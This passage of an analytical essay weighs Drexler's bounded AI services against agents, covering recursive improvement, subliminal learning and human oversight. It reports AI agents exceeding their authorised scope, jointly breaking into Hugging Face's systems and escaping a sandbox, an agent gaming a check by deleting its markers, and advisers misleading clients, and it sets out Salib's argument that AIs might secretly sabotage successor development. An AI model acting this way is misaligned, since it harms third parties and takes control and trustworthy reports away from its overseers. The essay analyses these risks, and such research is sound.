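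AISI then rewrote the September instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack on simulated internet targets, so clear instructions were not enough to prevent this, even without the ambiguity of the August test. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The older models never asked. A company that relies on its AI researcher to ask before doing something unusual needs a person to answer those requests, or at least an automatic reply that refuses permission.

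AISI thinks the main limitation is that a model may behave differently when it notices that its environment is simulated. AISI also drew on earlier incidents to design the test, so the 29.2 percent rate comes from a situation where people already expected trouble, and applying it to ordinary work would be a mistake.

OpenAI's safety documentation for Astra describes it as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This result and AISI's could both be right, although they seem to conflict. Astra may exceed its scope less often than Sol in ordinary coding work but more often in a cyber test with the filters off. Astra is also more capable, and the number of attacks a model completes depends on its skill as well as its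 willingness. Skill would not fully explain AISI's results, however, because AISI also found a higher rate of unsanctioned activity in general. OpenAI warns that a model's awareness of being evaluated limits what OpenAI's tests can establish.

OpenAI has since suspended the launch of a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* attributes the decision to concern that existing protections might not be enough for future models. A developer has a financial reason not to exaggerate a problem that holds back its product, so the decision suggests that OpenAI did not consider the problem solved. But one news outlet's brief explanation is weak evidence of the company's reasons, and it does not show how GPT-6.1 Astra behaved.

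Help Net Security also reports that in the same months Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems after a mistake left a test environment connected to the internet, and that an OpenAI agent broke into Australia's Medicare statistics portal.

### Warning or misconfigured test

People disagree about how much to read into these incidents. One of the Hugging Face investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence, called that incident "a major warning shot". In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier calls this kind of conduct "genie behavior". Willison (2026), a software developer, put more of the responsibility on the testers, writing that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies" with the safety filters off.

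There is a good case for blaming the tests, which combined hard or impossible tasks with disabled safeguards and instructions to attack something. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that its production software and instructions could reduce the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure in ExploitGym more than 100-fold. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were also a small minority of those OpenAI had started, at most a few percent if it had started 20,000 or more.

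That last figure is less comforting than it looks, because most agents never found the message board. The 533 that had been active on it for at least four hours before the attack began knew what the others were doing and had the opportunity to join in, and over 90 percent quickly did. These 533 agents were not a random sample, since many had found the board while looking for ways to cheat.

Impossible tasks are also harder to avoid than the word "misconfigured" suggests. OpenAI admits that, at the scale of its training, it is difficult to ensure that every problem can be solved in the intended way. Nobody can ensure this in research, because the answer isn't known in advance. If an engineer asks for a training method that needs a tenth less computing, there may be no such method, or none that the system can find in two days. A bounded AI researcher would regularly face jobs it could not complete,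 and it would need to report failure instead of looking for another way to pass the tests.

The incidents are strong evidence against the simple version of Drexler's argument, in which a limited assignment is enough to keep a system's conduct limited, though not against every version. Of the 100 agents whose reasons the investigators examined, 66 expressed an interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. Instrumental convergence predicts these intermediate aims, and they appeared in jobs lasting days. Hugging Face's systems were broken into even though nothing in the reports suggests that the agents wanted long-term power.

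Drexler's full version also requires a penalty for using resources outside the task and for causing unintended effects. The ExploitGym agents' scores included no such penalty, since OpenAI did not check how they had obtained their answers. Many of the agents also ran for several days alongside thousands of others, and could communicate through shared infrastructure. A designer following Drexler would have changed most of these conditions, so the incidents leave his full version largely untested.

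They do offer some support for time limits. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they were allowed to work. Activity on the board also fell sharply after a large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, apparently because something outside the test ended their runs. But the notes passed between agents show how a group can continue work that no single member has time to finish. To make a two-day limit effective, the company would also have to keep successive jobs from communicating.

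Limits on access also have to get stronger as systems become more capable. AISI later tested models on a simulated attack on a company network, with the internet off. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed the attack. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its uninterrupted runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, although a setup error gave both models more access at the start than AISI had intended. A company that tested its sandbox against Sol would have learned little about whether the sandbox could contain either Astra model.

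## Improving AI without a system that rewrites itself

Suppose the company's AI researcher finds a cheaper training method within its two days and stops. The company can use the method to train a better AI researcher, which gets the next job. After enough rounds, the company could have far more capable AI, although every job was bounded. This would be recursive improvement without a system that rewrites itself, and Drexler argues that it could be as fast as Good's intelligence explosion.

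### One cycle of improvement

For example, an engineer asks version 7 of an AI researcher for a cheaper training method, and it proposes several. Other software uses each method to train a candidate, and a testing service tries the candidates on problems they have not seen. The engineers release the best candidate as version 8, which does the research in the next cycle. Version 7 remains unchanged on the company's disk, so the engineers can go back to it if version 8 turns out badly.

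People can be involved in such a cycle in different ways, and Drexler separates participation, guidance and monitoring. People participate when they act inside the cycle, so that the work may have to wait for them. They guide it by setting objectives and judging results. They monitor it by watching where information and computing power go, and what the finished components can do, so that they can step in. For the company, the roles might fall like this:

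| Step | Who or what does it | People's role |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the goal and the tests | Engineers | Guidance |
| Propose training methods | Version 7 | Monitoring |
| Train the candidates | Training software | Monitoring |
| Test the candidates | Testing service | Guidance, when engineers judge the results |
| Release version 8 in a fixed form | Engineers | Participation, if the release waits for their approval |
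| Start the next cycle | Version 8 | Monitoring |

Drexler gives practical reasons for keeping the system that builds AI separate from the systems it builds. Developers can pool data from many running copies of a system, train an upgrade in one place and test it before anyone uses it. Doing all of this within a single agent would be harder. He adds that a system has to be good at building AI before it can improve itself into something dangerous, so developers could put that skill to ordinary use first. This assumes that skill at AI research and dangerous skills such as hacking develop separately, which is doubtful because both draw on the same knowledge of computers.

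This cycle is closer to self-improvement than it looks. Drexler accepts that people may naturally call the process self-modification if new code automatically replaces the old. If the company drops the approval step to save time, its several programs together come close to being a system that rewrites itself.

A fixed network can also change its behaviour through the notes it keeps and the tools it writes. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, a programming agent that changes its own tools while it works on a problem, so tests before release can't cover the tools it makes later.

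### Getting a safe learning program from an untrusted system

Drexler also considers a near-worst case, in which the systems able to build better AI are opaque and nobody trusts them. He assumes that general intelligence is indivisible, so engineers cannot remove the dangerous parts. But they still have copies of earlier, harmless versions. They can rerun development from those copies with different training data, simulated environments and objectives to produce a varied set of systems.

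The engineers then make these systems compete to write the most compact "learning kernel". This is a program that, given computing power, some standard components and a set of sample tasks, can produce systems that perform the tasks. The tasks would be as varied as translation, robot control, chemical synthesis and proving theorems. Among the kernels that do well enough on all of them, the winner is the one with the lowest value of

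description length + c × resources used.

The description length is the number of bits in the program's compressed form. The weight c is small and serves only to exclude kernels that use an unreasonable amount of computing.

The contest works because knowledge takes up space. A program that can learn French from text does not need to contain any French. Suppose one kernel takes 800,000 bits and a rival adds 50,000 bits of facts about people and computer networks, which a trained system could learn later from its data. The rival loses because it is larger. Drexler concludes that strong competition would remove virtually all knowledge of the world, including the knowledge a dangerous plan would need, even if the systems writing the kernels were untrustworthy. Engineers could then train the clean kernel on data they choose.

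This should work best against large bodies of knowledge. A deliberate flaw that makes the trained systems easier to hijack might take only 100 bits, or about 0.01 percent of the winning kernel. The contest would remove it only if a rival came within about 100 bits of the shortest possible program.

A more practical limit is also that the company still has to control what the program learns, because a clean kernel protects only against what an untrusted designer might hide in the program. As Drexler points out, AI researchers already work on compact learning programs. The code that defines and trains a language model is short and contains almost no knowledge of the world. OpenAI's models still learned habits of cheating in training, which comes after the stage that the contest would clean up.

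### Whether a new version inherits traits from the old one

The kernel proposal assumes that a product need not inherit everything its maker knows. This is surely possible, since AlphaZero lacks many skills that the DeepMind engineers who built it have. But developers often train one model on another model's output, which can pass on more than they intend.

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a language model, the teacher, a preference for a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out any explicit reference to the animal and trained a second model, the student, on the remaining data. The student picked up the same preference. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the proposed explanation, which depends on teacher and student starting as the same network.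 Giving the teacher a preference moves its weights in some direction, and training the student to imitate the teacher, even on numbers, moves the student's weights in a similar direction. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer when the two networks started from independent random weights.

Tang and colleagues tested this condition on small models from the Pythia family, varying the starting weights and the order of the original training data. They compared each student with controls that had learned from an unbiased model's numbers, and counted the students that named the animal with a higher probability than every control:

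| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Even with neither in common, far more students beat every control than chance would explain, and one gained 61 points. So a shared starting point is not necessary, although transfer is usually much weaker without it. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between two other model families, OLMo and Qwen. After learning from an OLMo teacher that favoured tigers, a Qwen student named tigers 2.6 percent of the time, down from 8.4 percent before training. The results are compatible if transfer between unrelated models is possible but rare and weak, because Tang and colleagues searched thousands of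 runs with different training settings for any sign of it.

A person checking the numbers would be unlikely to notice the signal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a finding that most of the signal is in a few positions where teachers with different traits would have written different things. Tang and colleagues found that in the Pythia models, much of the signal was in how often each number appeared. When they replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, 40 to 92 percent of the transfer remained, compared with only 5 to 36 percent in four OLMo models. Testing the student for the teacher's exact trait may not be enough either, because students can also pick up related traits, as *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports.

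Saying "owl" more often is very different from inheriting a goal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that most of these experiments cannot show whether the student acquires the teacher's preference or only the concept of the thing the teacher prefers. But the paper notes that backdoors, hidden triggers for some behaviour, can also pass from teacher to student.

If version 7 writes training data for version 8 and both start from the same network, the company has created the conditions under which traits transfer most strongly. It could start version 8 from new random weights, but that would require a full training run. Keeping version 7 away from the training data would not be enough if it still graded version 8's work. Tang and colleagues also had student models write their own text and learn from the teacher's probabilities for each next word, and preferences passed over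 more consistently and with less training. Testing version 7 for a trait is also not enough to predict how much of it will pass on. Two teachers with about the same bias could pass on very different amounts of it, depending on where the preference had appeared in the documents they learned it from.

### What selection does over many cycles

No component in Drexler's cycle has the task of improving itself or reshaping the world. Developers keep the versions that do well on some bounded task and set the others aside. Drexler infers that the systems compete only at doing such tasks well, but selection can also favour traits that developers did not intend.

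Suppose 1 percent of candidate versions have a habit of gaming the tests, and new versions inherit it from the old ones. If gaming makes a version 20 percent more likely to be the basis for the next generation, the odds of finding the habit grow by a factor of 1.2 each cycle. After *n* cycles they are

(0.01 / 0.99) × 1.2ⁿ.

After 25 cycles about half of all versions game the tests, and after 50 cycles about 99 percent do, even though no version planned this and the engineers never chose it. Giving every job a deadline and a resource limit would not change the result, because the habit spreads through the choice of which version to build on.

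*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a working example of such a process. It is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that changes its own code only when it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so the researchers used tests instead. They started with one programming agent, made up of a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and two simple tools. In each round, the process picks an agent from an archive. That agent studies the records of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its own code. The copy joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

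After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software repositories, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On another programming test, Polyglot, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The language model stayed the same throughout, but the agents had given themselves better editing tools and learned to make several attempts and pick the best. These changes also helped a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved 19.0 percent of the SWE-bench problems with the first agent's code and 59.5 percent with the best agent's.

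Zhang and colleagues call this self-improvement, but it fits Drexler's cycle quite well, since each new agent is a separate version that is tested before it builds anything. When they had the original agent make all the changes, gains tapered off quickly, which suggests that the agent making the changes has to improve too for progress to continue. This also happens in Drexler's cycle, where version 8 does the research that leads to version 9.

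The process also produced a clear case of gaming. Language models sometimes falsely claim to have used a tool, and Zhang and colleagues set the system to reduce these claims. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' check relied on. They found no harmful behaviour in the main runs, but they warn that if a test leaves out something people care about, such as safety, the loop could make the problem worse with each generation.

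AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system from 2025, improves programs without changing the language model that writes them. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes, the language model changes the better programs in a population, and an evaluator, which the user normally supplies, scores the results. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey, lists uses that include faster matrix multiplication, data-centre scheduling and circuit design, all of which can make AI cheaper to build and run. This is recursive improvement without a self-modifying agent, much as Drexler described it, though people choose the problems.

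Some newer systems leave less of the process fixed. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agents could not change the rules for keeping agents and choosing which to build on. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes two systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, in which the procedure for making changes can also be changed. Another successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search by how well all of an agent's descendants perform. This makes sense for finding agents that are good at improving agents, but it also means that selection acts directly on what an agent passes on, including any habit of gaming that raises its descendants' scores.

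The company can limit this by changing its tests often, keeping some of them out of the selection process, and looking into any version that does much better on the tests used for selection than on the others. In the example above, the habit spreads only because gaming raises a version's chances by 20 percent. If a second set of tests removed that advantage, the share would stay at about 1 percent.

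### Supervising the loop from outside

The cycle may be too fast for people to keep up with those extra checks. Drexler thinks this need not force a choice between speed and safety. Research on basic AI technology, such as training methods, does not have to affect the outside world directly. People can guide and monitor it without delaying it, and spend more time on the resulting products.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's run on SWE-bench produced 80 agents in about two weeks, or roughly one every four hours. A reviewer who needed a day for each agent would have checked about 14 in that time. The company could check only a sample, use AI to help with the checking, or make each new version wait for approval. Waiting for approval would make the reviewer a participant in the cycle, in Drexler's terms, and slow it down. Without that wait, new versions will build on ones that nobody has checked.

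Finding a flaw late is sometimes acceptable. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive records where each agent came from, so engineers who find a flaw in one agent can discard it and its descendants. They lose some work but can restart from a sound version. But this does not undo anything a version has already done outside the company. OpenAI linked the Hugging Face attack to its agents a week after the attack ended. At one new version every four hours, a system would go through about 40 versions in that week.

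Basic research can also reach the outside world without anyone intending it. The OpenAI model that broke out of its sandbox to publish a result was working on a training method, the kind of research Drexler expects to stay inside the loop. His argument therefore depends on effective containment, which outside monitoring cannot replace.

Drexler expects people to move from technical work towards describing tasks and judging results, and AlphaEvolve's users have done much of that. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out the constraints and rewards that would lead the system to valid solutions. So guidance can take a lot of time even when it happens outside the loop. The work is worthwhile because a carelessly designed evaluator has flaws that the loop can exploit. But a company in a hurry could skip much of it and still see scores rise.

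### Whether a system would want a better successor

In all these experiments, people set up the improvement. The older worry is that an AI with its own goal would start the process itself. Omohundro argued in 2008 that almost any goal gives a system a reason to improve itself, since a more capable system is better at reaching its goal and each improvement helps with everything it does afterwards. The company's system with the standing goal of "better AI" would have a second reason, because improving itself would also directly serve that goal.

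Salib (2024), a law professor, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that such a system might refuse. The argument starts from the usual reasons for thinking that advanced AI threatens people. A very capable system may have goals that conflict with its maker's, and nobody knows how to prevent this reliably. An AI that builds a more capable AI faces the same risk as its human makers. Good's selfish machine had a similar reason to hesitate. Two of the aims on Bostrom's list conflict, because becoming more intelligent may endanger the system's present goals.

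Copying the goal into the successor may not solve the problem. In Salib's example, an AI that makes paperclips builds a better one with the same goal. If each cares only about the paperclips it makes, they compete for the same metal. If they share one objective, the successor may still learn to value something different in training. The first AI might have learned to value bending metal into shape, while the second finds casting more efficient and comes to value that. The second makes more paperclips, but by the first AI's values it wastes metal.

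To show that such shifts happen, Salib cites an experiment in which an AI was rewarded for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, so the AI learned to collect every one. When the researchers later gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use.

Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the danger of doing so, and give a successor the right goals. If it could improve itself before it could recognise the danger, it would start at once. If it could already give a successor the right goals, it would have no reason to stop. But he thinks recognising the danger is the easiest of the three, because most people can follow the argument and very few can advance AI research. Giving a successor the right goals looks hardest. He therefore predicts that if the choice were left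 to AI systems, AI progress would level off at roughly human ability, which would leave people time to learn how to give AI the right goals first. If that turned out to be easy, he adds, people would probably manage it soon as well.

The argument is strongest for improvements that involve retraining. Salib also considers exact copies and faster hardware, and thinks both could still produce conflicts. But the agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled their score on SWE-bench by improving the tools and methods around an unchanged network. An AI that wanted to keep its goals could improve this way with much less risk of changing them. Subliminal learning may weaken the argument a little further. A model that trains a successor from its own starting network passes on some of its traits unintentionally, which human makers cannot do. But this would be an unreliable way to preserve a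 goal, because related traits can also be passed on.

Refusing also helps the AI only if nobody else builds the successor. Suppose people will replace the AI within a year anyway, and the replacement has a 1 percent chance of sharing its goal if it refuses to help, but a 20 percent chance if it does the work itself. The AI then has a good reason to build the successor, even though it will probably fail to pass on its goal. Salib recognizes that people might continue anyway, and suggests that AI systems could work together to stop them by corrupting their data or adding bugs to their code. He counts this as a way AI might save people from building something worse, but a company has already lost control of an AI researcher that secretly sabotages its work.

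Salib notes in a footnote that people might use narrow AI systems with no awareness of their own goals to improve AI. He calls this "a serious danger" but excludes it from his argument, because such systems would have nothing to protect. Drexler's cycle can work in much the same way. If version 7 really cares only about its two-day job, it has no reason to fear version 8, so any decision to slow down has to come from the company.

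## The argument that a service carries the same risk as an agent

A critic can accept that a company could improve its AI through a series of bounded jobs and still doubt that the company is any safer for it. The critic's argument has four premises:

1. Improving general AI takes broad knowledge of the world and planning over long periods, so a service that does it well must be capable of both.
2. A plan from such a powerful planner is dangerous whoever carries it out.
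3. Users will let the service act on its own plans, because a system that acts is worth more to them than one that only advises.
4. People cannot verify that a system more intelligent than they are is staying within its limits.

The critic concludes that a service able to improve general AI carries the same risk as an agent. Different people have defended different premises of this argument, some of them years before Drexler wrote.

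### What an AI researcher needs to know

Designing better AI seems to call for wide knowledge. An AI that does this work can judge a training method better if it knows what customers will do with the finished model. Research programmes can also last for years, and a system that can plan one could presumably plan other things too.

Drexler replies that AI research is more abstract than this suggests. To train a translation program, for example, engineers need text in two languages. But a program that searches for better designs of translation programs may need only each design's score, and a program that improves the search method has even less to do with French or German. Each task also has limited time and computing. Drexler thinks broad knowledge is harmless in itself, whether a system uses it to drive a car or to design a city's transport network. But he leaves open how many tasks are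 like translation in this way, and he warns of "enormous risks" if autonomous corporations used the same knowledge to maximise profit without constraint.

This reply fits the specialised software of 2019 better than language models, which learn about chemistry, psychology and computer security before anyone gives them a research task. The same is true of his claim that a limited task limits a system's abilities.

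The company has more control over long-range planning. An engineer decides what to ask for next, and the AI researcher plans only two days of work at a time. Ngo points out in *Comments on CAIS* that somebody has to combine the bounded pieces. A service that could do this for any task would need superhuman planning, a broad understanding of the world and probably jobs of unlimited length, because it would have to carry out complicated plans. He guesses that Drexler would build this overseer from bounded services too. At the company, the engineer is the overseer, so the premise about planning becomes much more plausible once the company automates the engineer's job.

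### A plan maker and a plan executor

In the online discussion of his summary of Drexler's report, Shah described how two bounded services could handle a long project. A plan maker spends an hour producing a plan, and a plan executor carries out the next step of a plan in progress. Shah argued that the combination would be generally intelligent but would have no reason to gather resources or avoid shutdown, since neither service pursues a long-term goal.

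Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, asked what would happen if someone told the plan maker to cure cancer. Despite its one-hour limit, it could return a plan that ends cancer by causing human extinction. The plan could include deceiving anyone who might interfere. The plan maker would have no goal of surviving past the hour, but the executor could still carry out the plan.

Shah admitted that he had "definitely said the wrong thing". The dangerous subgoals had moved into the plan, where he felt they would be easier to deal with, though he could not say exactly why. One reason he later gave was that people can look at a plan before anyone acts on it, or have a model of human approval check it. A single opaque agent's plans are somewhere inside its network. Dai had already considered a developer who wants quick results and trains the plan maker to write for machines instead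 of people. Shah replied that if inspection is easy enough, it could become standard practice, and developers would gain little by removing it.

Inspecting an AI's plans works best when bad plans are easy to recognize. *Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical AI that is asked to "prevent human suffering" and produces two plans, one to kill everyone and one to cure all diseases and keep everyone young. A person reading both plans could easily choose between them. *Tools want to become agents* presents a harder case. The AI is one of its owner's most useful resources, so the best plan for many goals may be to let the AI carry them out. That plan might look reasonable, but approving it could mean giving up the chance to inspect what the AI does next.

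Drexler responds to the cancer example by arguing that nobody needs to give a single system the task of curing cancer. Medical research consists of many jobs, such as modelling cells, running experiments, allocating money and treating patients. Regulators, doctors and patients must approve some steps, often by law. AI could do or assist with each job without any service having the whole goal. This would prevent Dai's disaster as long as people kept the jobs separate, but Dai was asking about a person who connects the services anyway. If safe development costs little extra, Drexler regards unsafe development as a problem of bad actors. That blames the right people but doesn't make the plan less dangerous.

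### Advice and manipulation

A system that can only give advice might still get its way by manipulating the people it advises. Drexler proposes to remove the incentive by changing what engineers reward. Let q be the probability that a client follows a piece of advice, and V the value of the result if the client does. If ignoring the advice is worth 0, an adviser that maximises results maximises

q × V.

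Suppose a training method would be worth 10 to the company. If the adviser described it accurately, the engineers would adopt it with probability 0.6, for an expected value of 6. If the adviser played down the risks, the probability would rise to 0.9 and the expected value to 9, so an adviser rewarded for expected value does better by misleading them. Drexler would reward the adviser only for V, the value of the result if the client follows the advice. Both descriptions would then score 10, so the adviser would have no incentive to mislead the engineers or to be honest. The company would therefore also have to reward accurate descriptions.

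The method can also go wrong when an adviser has many different clients. Suppose a treatment works for 90 percent of mildly ill patients and 50 percent of severely ill ones. With equal numbers of each, it works for 70 percent of those who take it. If the adviser scares severely ill patients away from the treatment, the success rate rises to 90 percent, although no patient is better off. Engineers would have to compare similar patients to remove this incentive.

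Drexler is more worried about competition between developers. If they succeed by attracting users, the most appealing advice will often beat the most useful, much as attention-grabbing news can beat accurate news. He expects the leading concern to be people who use AI to deceive others for profit or power.

### Whether people would keep AI as a tool

The debate over whether users would let AI act predates Drexler's report. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, which studied the dangers of advanced AI. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument for what he called tool AI. He starts with the example of Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can ask for another. Karnofsky saw no reason for such a program to trick anyone.

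Karnofsky described a tool and an agent that both calculate which action would maximise some quantity. The tool then explains the action to the user, whereas the agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, as he thought they could in most modern software, they can choose to build the tool. He expected general AI to take this form by default, and thought such a tool might even help make agents safe.

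Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that most software acts without human approval. A computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People notice only the programs that require their approval. He accepted that a system limited to giving plans might turn out to be the best design, but he denied that it was the obvious one or that making it safe would take less expertise.

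The essayist Gwern makes the economic case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. The faster the rest of a process becomes, the more a human step holds it back. If people account for a share h of the total time, removing them speeds up the process by a factor of

1 / (1 − h).

Suppose the company's AI researcher works for 48 hours and an engineer then spends 4 hours reviewing the result. Dropping the review would make the cycle about 8 percent faster. If a later AI researcher does the same work in 4 hours, dropping the review would double the speed. The company might reasonably keep the review in the first case and come under heavy pressure to drop it in the second, even though the review is no less useful.

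Human checks can also lose their value. Gwern describes advanced chess, in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they chose among the program's suggestions. By about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games, and people now contribute mainly by preparing openings. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is a poor guide to decisions where people disagree about what they want.

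Drexler makes much the same distinction between tactical and strategic decisions. He expects competition to push people to hand over decisions where fractions of a second matter, as in missile defence. Strategic decisions, though, usually allow time to think, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. The United States planned its nuclear strategy over decades, even though that strategy includes very fast responses. Drexler argues that senior decision makers can therefore keep their authority without falling behind, and that they will want to keep it.

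Ngo's counterexample is a company whose chief executive can no longer improve on one AI's advice or another AI's execution of it. The company then has no reason to keep the chief executive, so it combines its AI services into one system that makes decisions and acts, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

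Shah thought a human chief executive could stay without slowing the company much. He compared this to his use of Google Maps, where he nearly always follows the route but checks that it does not lead down a closed road. Ngo replied that the AI would then be the real chief executive, and the human would have the role of today's board of directors. Shah partly accepted the comparison, but noted that people have a good deal more control over chief executives than they would have over an AI maximising a long-term goal.

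Events since 2012 support Yudkowsky and Gwern's view that users want AI that acts. Language models first became popular for answering questions, as Karnofsky might have expected, but developers soon gave them tools and sold them as agents. According to *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, AI companies are doing this because it makes business sense and their users want it. But a customer who lets an agent edit files until a program works has still given it a task with an end. The critic's argument leads to the worst outcomes only if there is also demand for AI with open-ended goals, and that demand is much less well established.

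### Checking a system that outthinks its users

Even a user who wants to check every plan may not be able to. Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that recommends a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer. If a scientist asks why it would work, the answer may be a calculation no person can follow. When the chess computer Deep Blue recommended a move, the full reason was a tree of billions of possible continuations.

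Requiring explanations that people can understand creates another problem, because the AI may choose explanations for their effect on the reader. A reader of the 2012 debate imagined a patient who asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The AI replies that the patient will die soon, whatever anyone does, and the patient reads this and dies by suicide. The prediction has come true, and the disease is gone at no cost. This crude example shows why rewarding an AI for accurate predictions is not enough, since a prediction can come true because of its effect on the person who reads it.

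Drexler's answer is to have other AI systems do much of the checking. A critic as capable as the planner can look for harmful side effects and warn people about them. Some results are also much easier to check than to produce. The company can test a training method by training a model with it and measuring the model's accuracy and the computing used. This would catch a method that does not work, but probably not one that leaves a hidden flaw in the model. The company would also need a reason to trust the critic. Giving the critic a narrower job makes this problem smaller but does not remove it.

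The strongest current defence of a non-agentic design is the case for Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025. The system would explain and predict but not act. One part would generate theories to explain observations, and another would use them to give probabilistic answers to questions. Bengio also founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. The proposal goes further than Drexler's, which allows agents with bounded goals, because Scientist AI is meant to have no goals in the world.

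One proposed use is as a guardrail that estimates how likely an agent's next action is to cause harm and blocks it if the probability is too high. Keeping several theories in mind matters here. Suppose the leading theory has a probability of 0.9 and gives the action a 0.001 chance of causing harm, while a rival theory has a probability of 0.1 and gives it a 0.2 chance. The overall estimate is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209,

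or about 2 percent. A guardrail with a limit of 1 percent would block the action, although the leading theory alone would have allowed it. People would not have to understand the agent's plan, but they would have to trust the estimate.

The older objections to tool AI apply to this proposal too. A user could ask the predictor which action is most likely to achieve a goal, take that action, report what happened and ask again. A short program could do the same without the user, which would make the predictor the main part of an agent. Bengio's design can make the predictor honest, but it cannot stop people from using it this way.

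Gwern also argues that a sufficiently capable tool will contain its own planning processes, which might discover dangerous aims. He thought this was mostly theoretical until GPT-3, which had only learned to predict text, proved good at imitating agents. Scientist AI is meant to avoid this by explaining what people write instead of imitating them. For example, it should treat a claim as something a person had reasons to make, whether or not it is true. A trained network might not work this way, for the same reason that bounded training may not produce bounded goals. Developers could compare its predictions with known outcomes, but they would have very few catastrophes to test it on, and predictions about catastrophes matter most.

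A pure predictor may also not be capable enough. Yudkowsky pointed out that people needed new mathematics and a computer cluster to show that any Rubik's Cube position can be solved in at most 20 moves. A planner that produced better solutions would have to do original research and write its own code. Gwern adds that a system learns more efficiently when it can choose which data to study and which experiments to run. This is a good reason to doubt that Scientist AI could replace agents in research. Its task as a guardrail is easier, because it only has to judge actions that another system proposes. It could also block any action it cannot assess, though the company would lose some useful work.

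### Possible harms and likely harms

The critic gives better reason to think that services can cause the same kinds of harm as agents than that they are equally likely to do so. Suppose one in every hundred jobs produces a harmful plan. An agent that carries out all its plans causes harm in 1 percent of jobs. If services produce equally bad plans but reviewers catch 80 percent of the harmful ones, services cause harm in 0.2 percent of jobs. But if services seemed so safe that people used them ten times as much as agents, they would cause twice as much harm in total.

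Ngo and Shah disagree with Drexler about where AI is heading, but both expect superintelligent services to be less likely than superintelligent agents to cause an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably bad). One of Shah's reasons is that services communicate through clear channels, which makes them easier to monitor. He thinks this advantage would shrink if developers merged the services to improve performance, because the combined system would be harder to understand.

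Ngo nevertheless thinks that technical researchers should concentrate on agents, although he is less sure of this than of his other claims. He argued that cutting a 50 percent risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5 percent risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5. If agents are ten times as dangerous as services, he added, they are the bigger threat whenever the chance that somebody eventually builds them is above 10 percent. Shah accepted the arithmetic but not the conclusion, because if services come first, people could use them to prevent or control agents. He put the chance of powerful services and good enough global coordination to do this at about 5 percent, a number he called completely made up.

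### Which services come first

Services can control agents only if the protective ones arrive in time, and Dai suspected that they would not. Many services that increase risk need only solve technical problems, but many that reduce it seem to need general reasoning. His example was a service that predicts how disruptive a new technology will be. It would have few past cases to learn from, and new technologies create situations unlike the old ones. By the time an AI could reason well enough to make reliable predictions, AI would probably have produced many risky technologies. Dai therefore opposed a push for comprehensive services until people better understood the order in which different services were likely to arrive.

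Shah was more hopeful because a world of services would already need services for testing, monitoring and evaluating objectives. Developers could add others to look for people's blind spots or for plans that close off future options. When Dai asked how developers would build the service that predicts disruption, Shah had no detailed answer.

General language models weaken Dai's argument somewhat, because the same model can look for flaws in software and discuss the social effects of a technology. But developers can train it much faster to find flaws, because a test like ExploitGym can score an attack automatically, while a forecast about society may take ten years to check. This makes the order Dai describes plausible, at least for skills that improve through automatic scoring.

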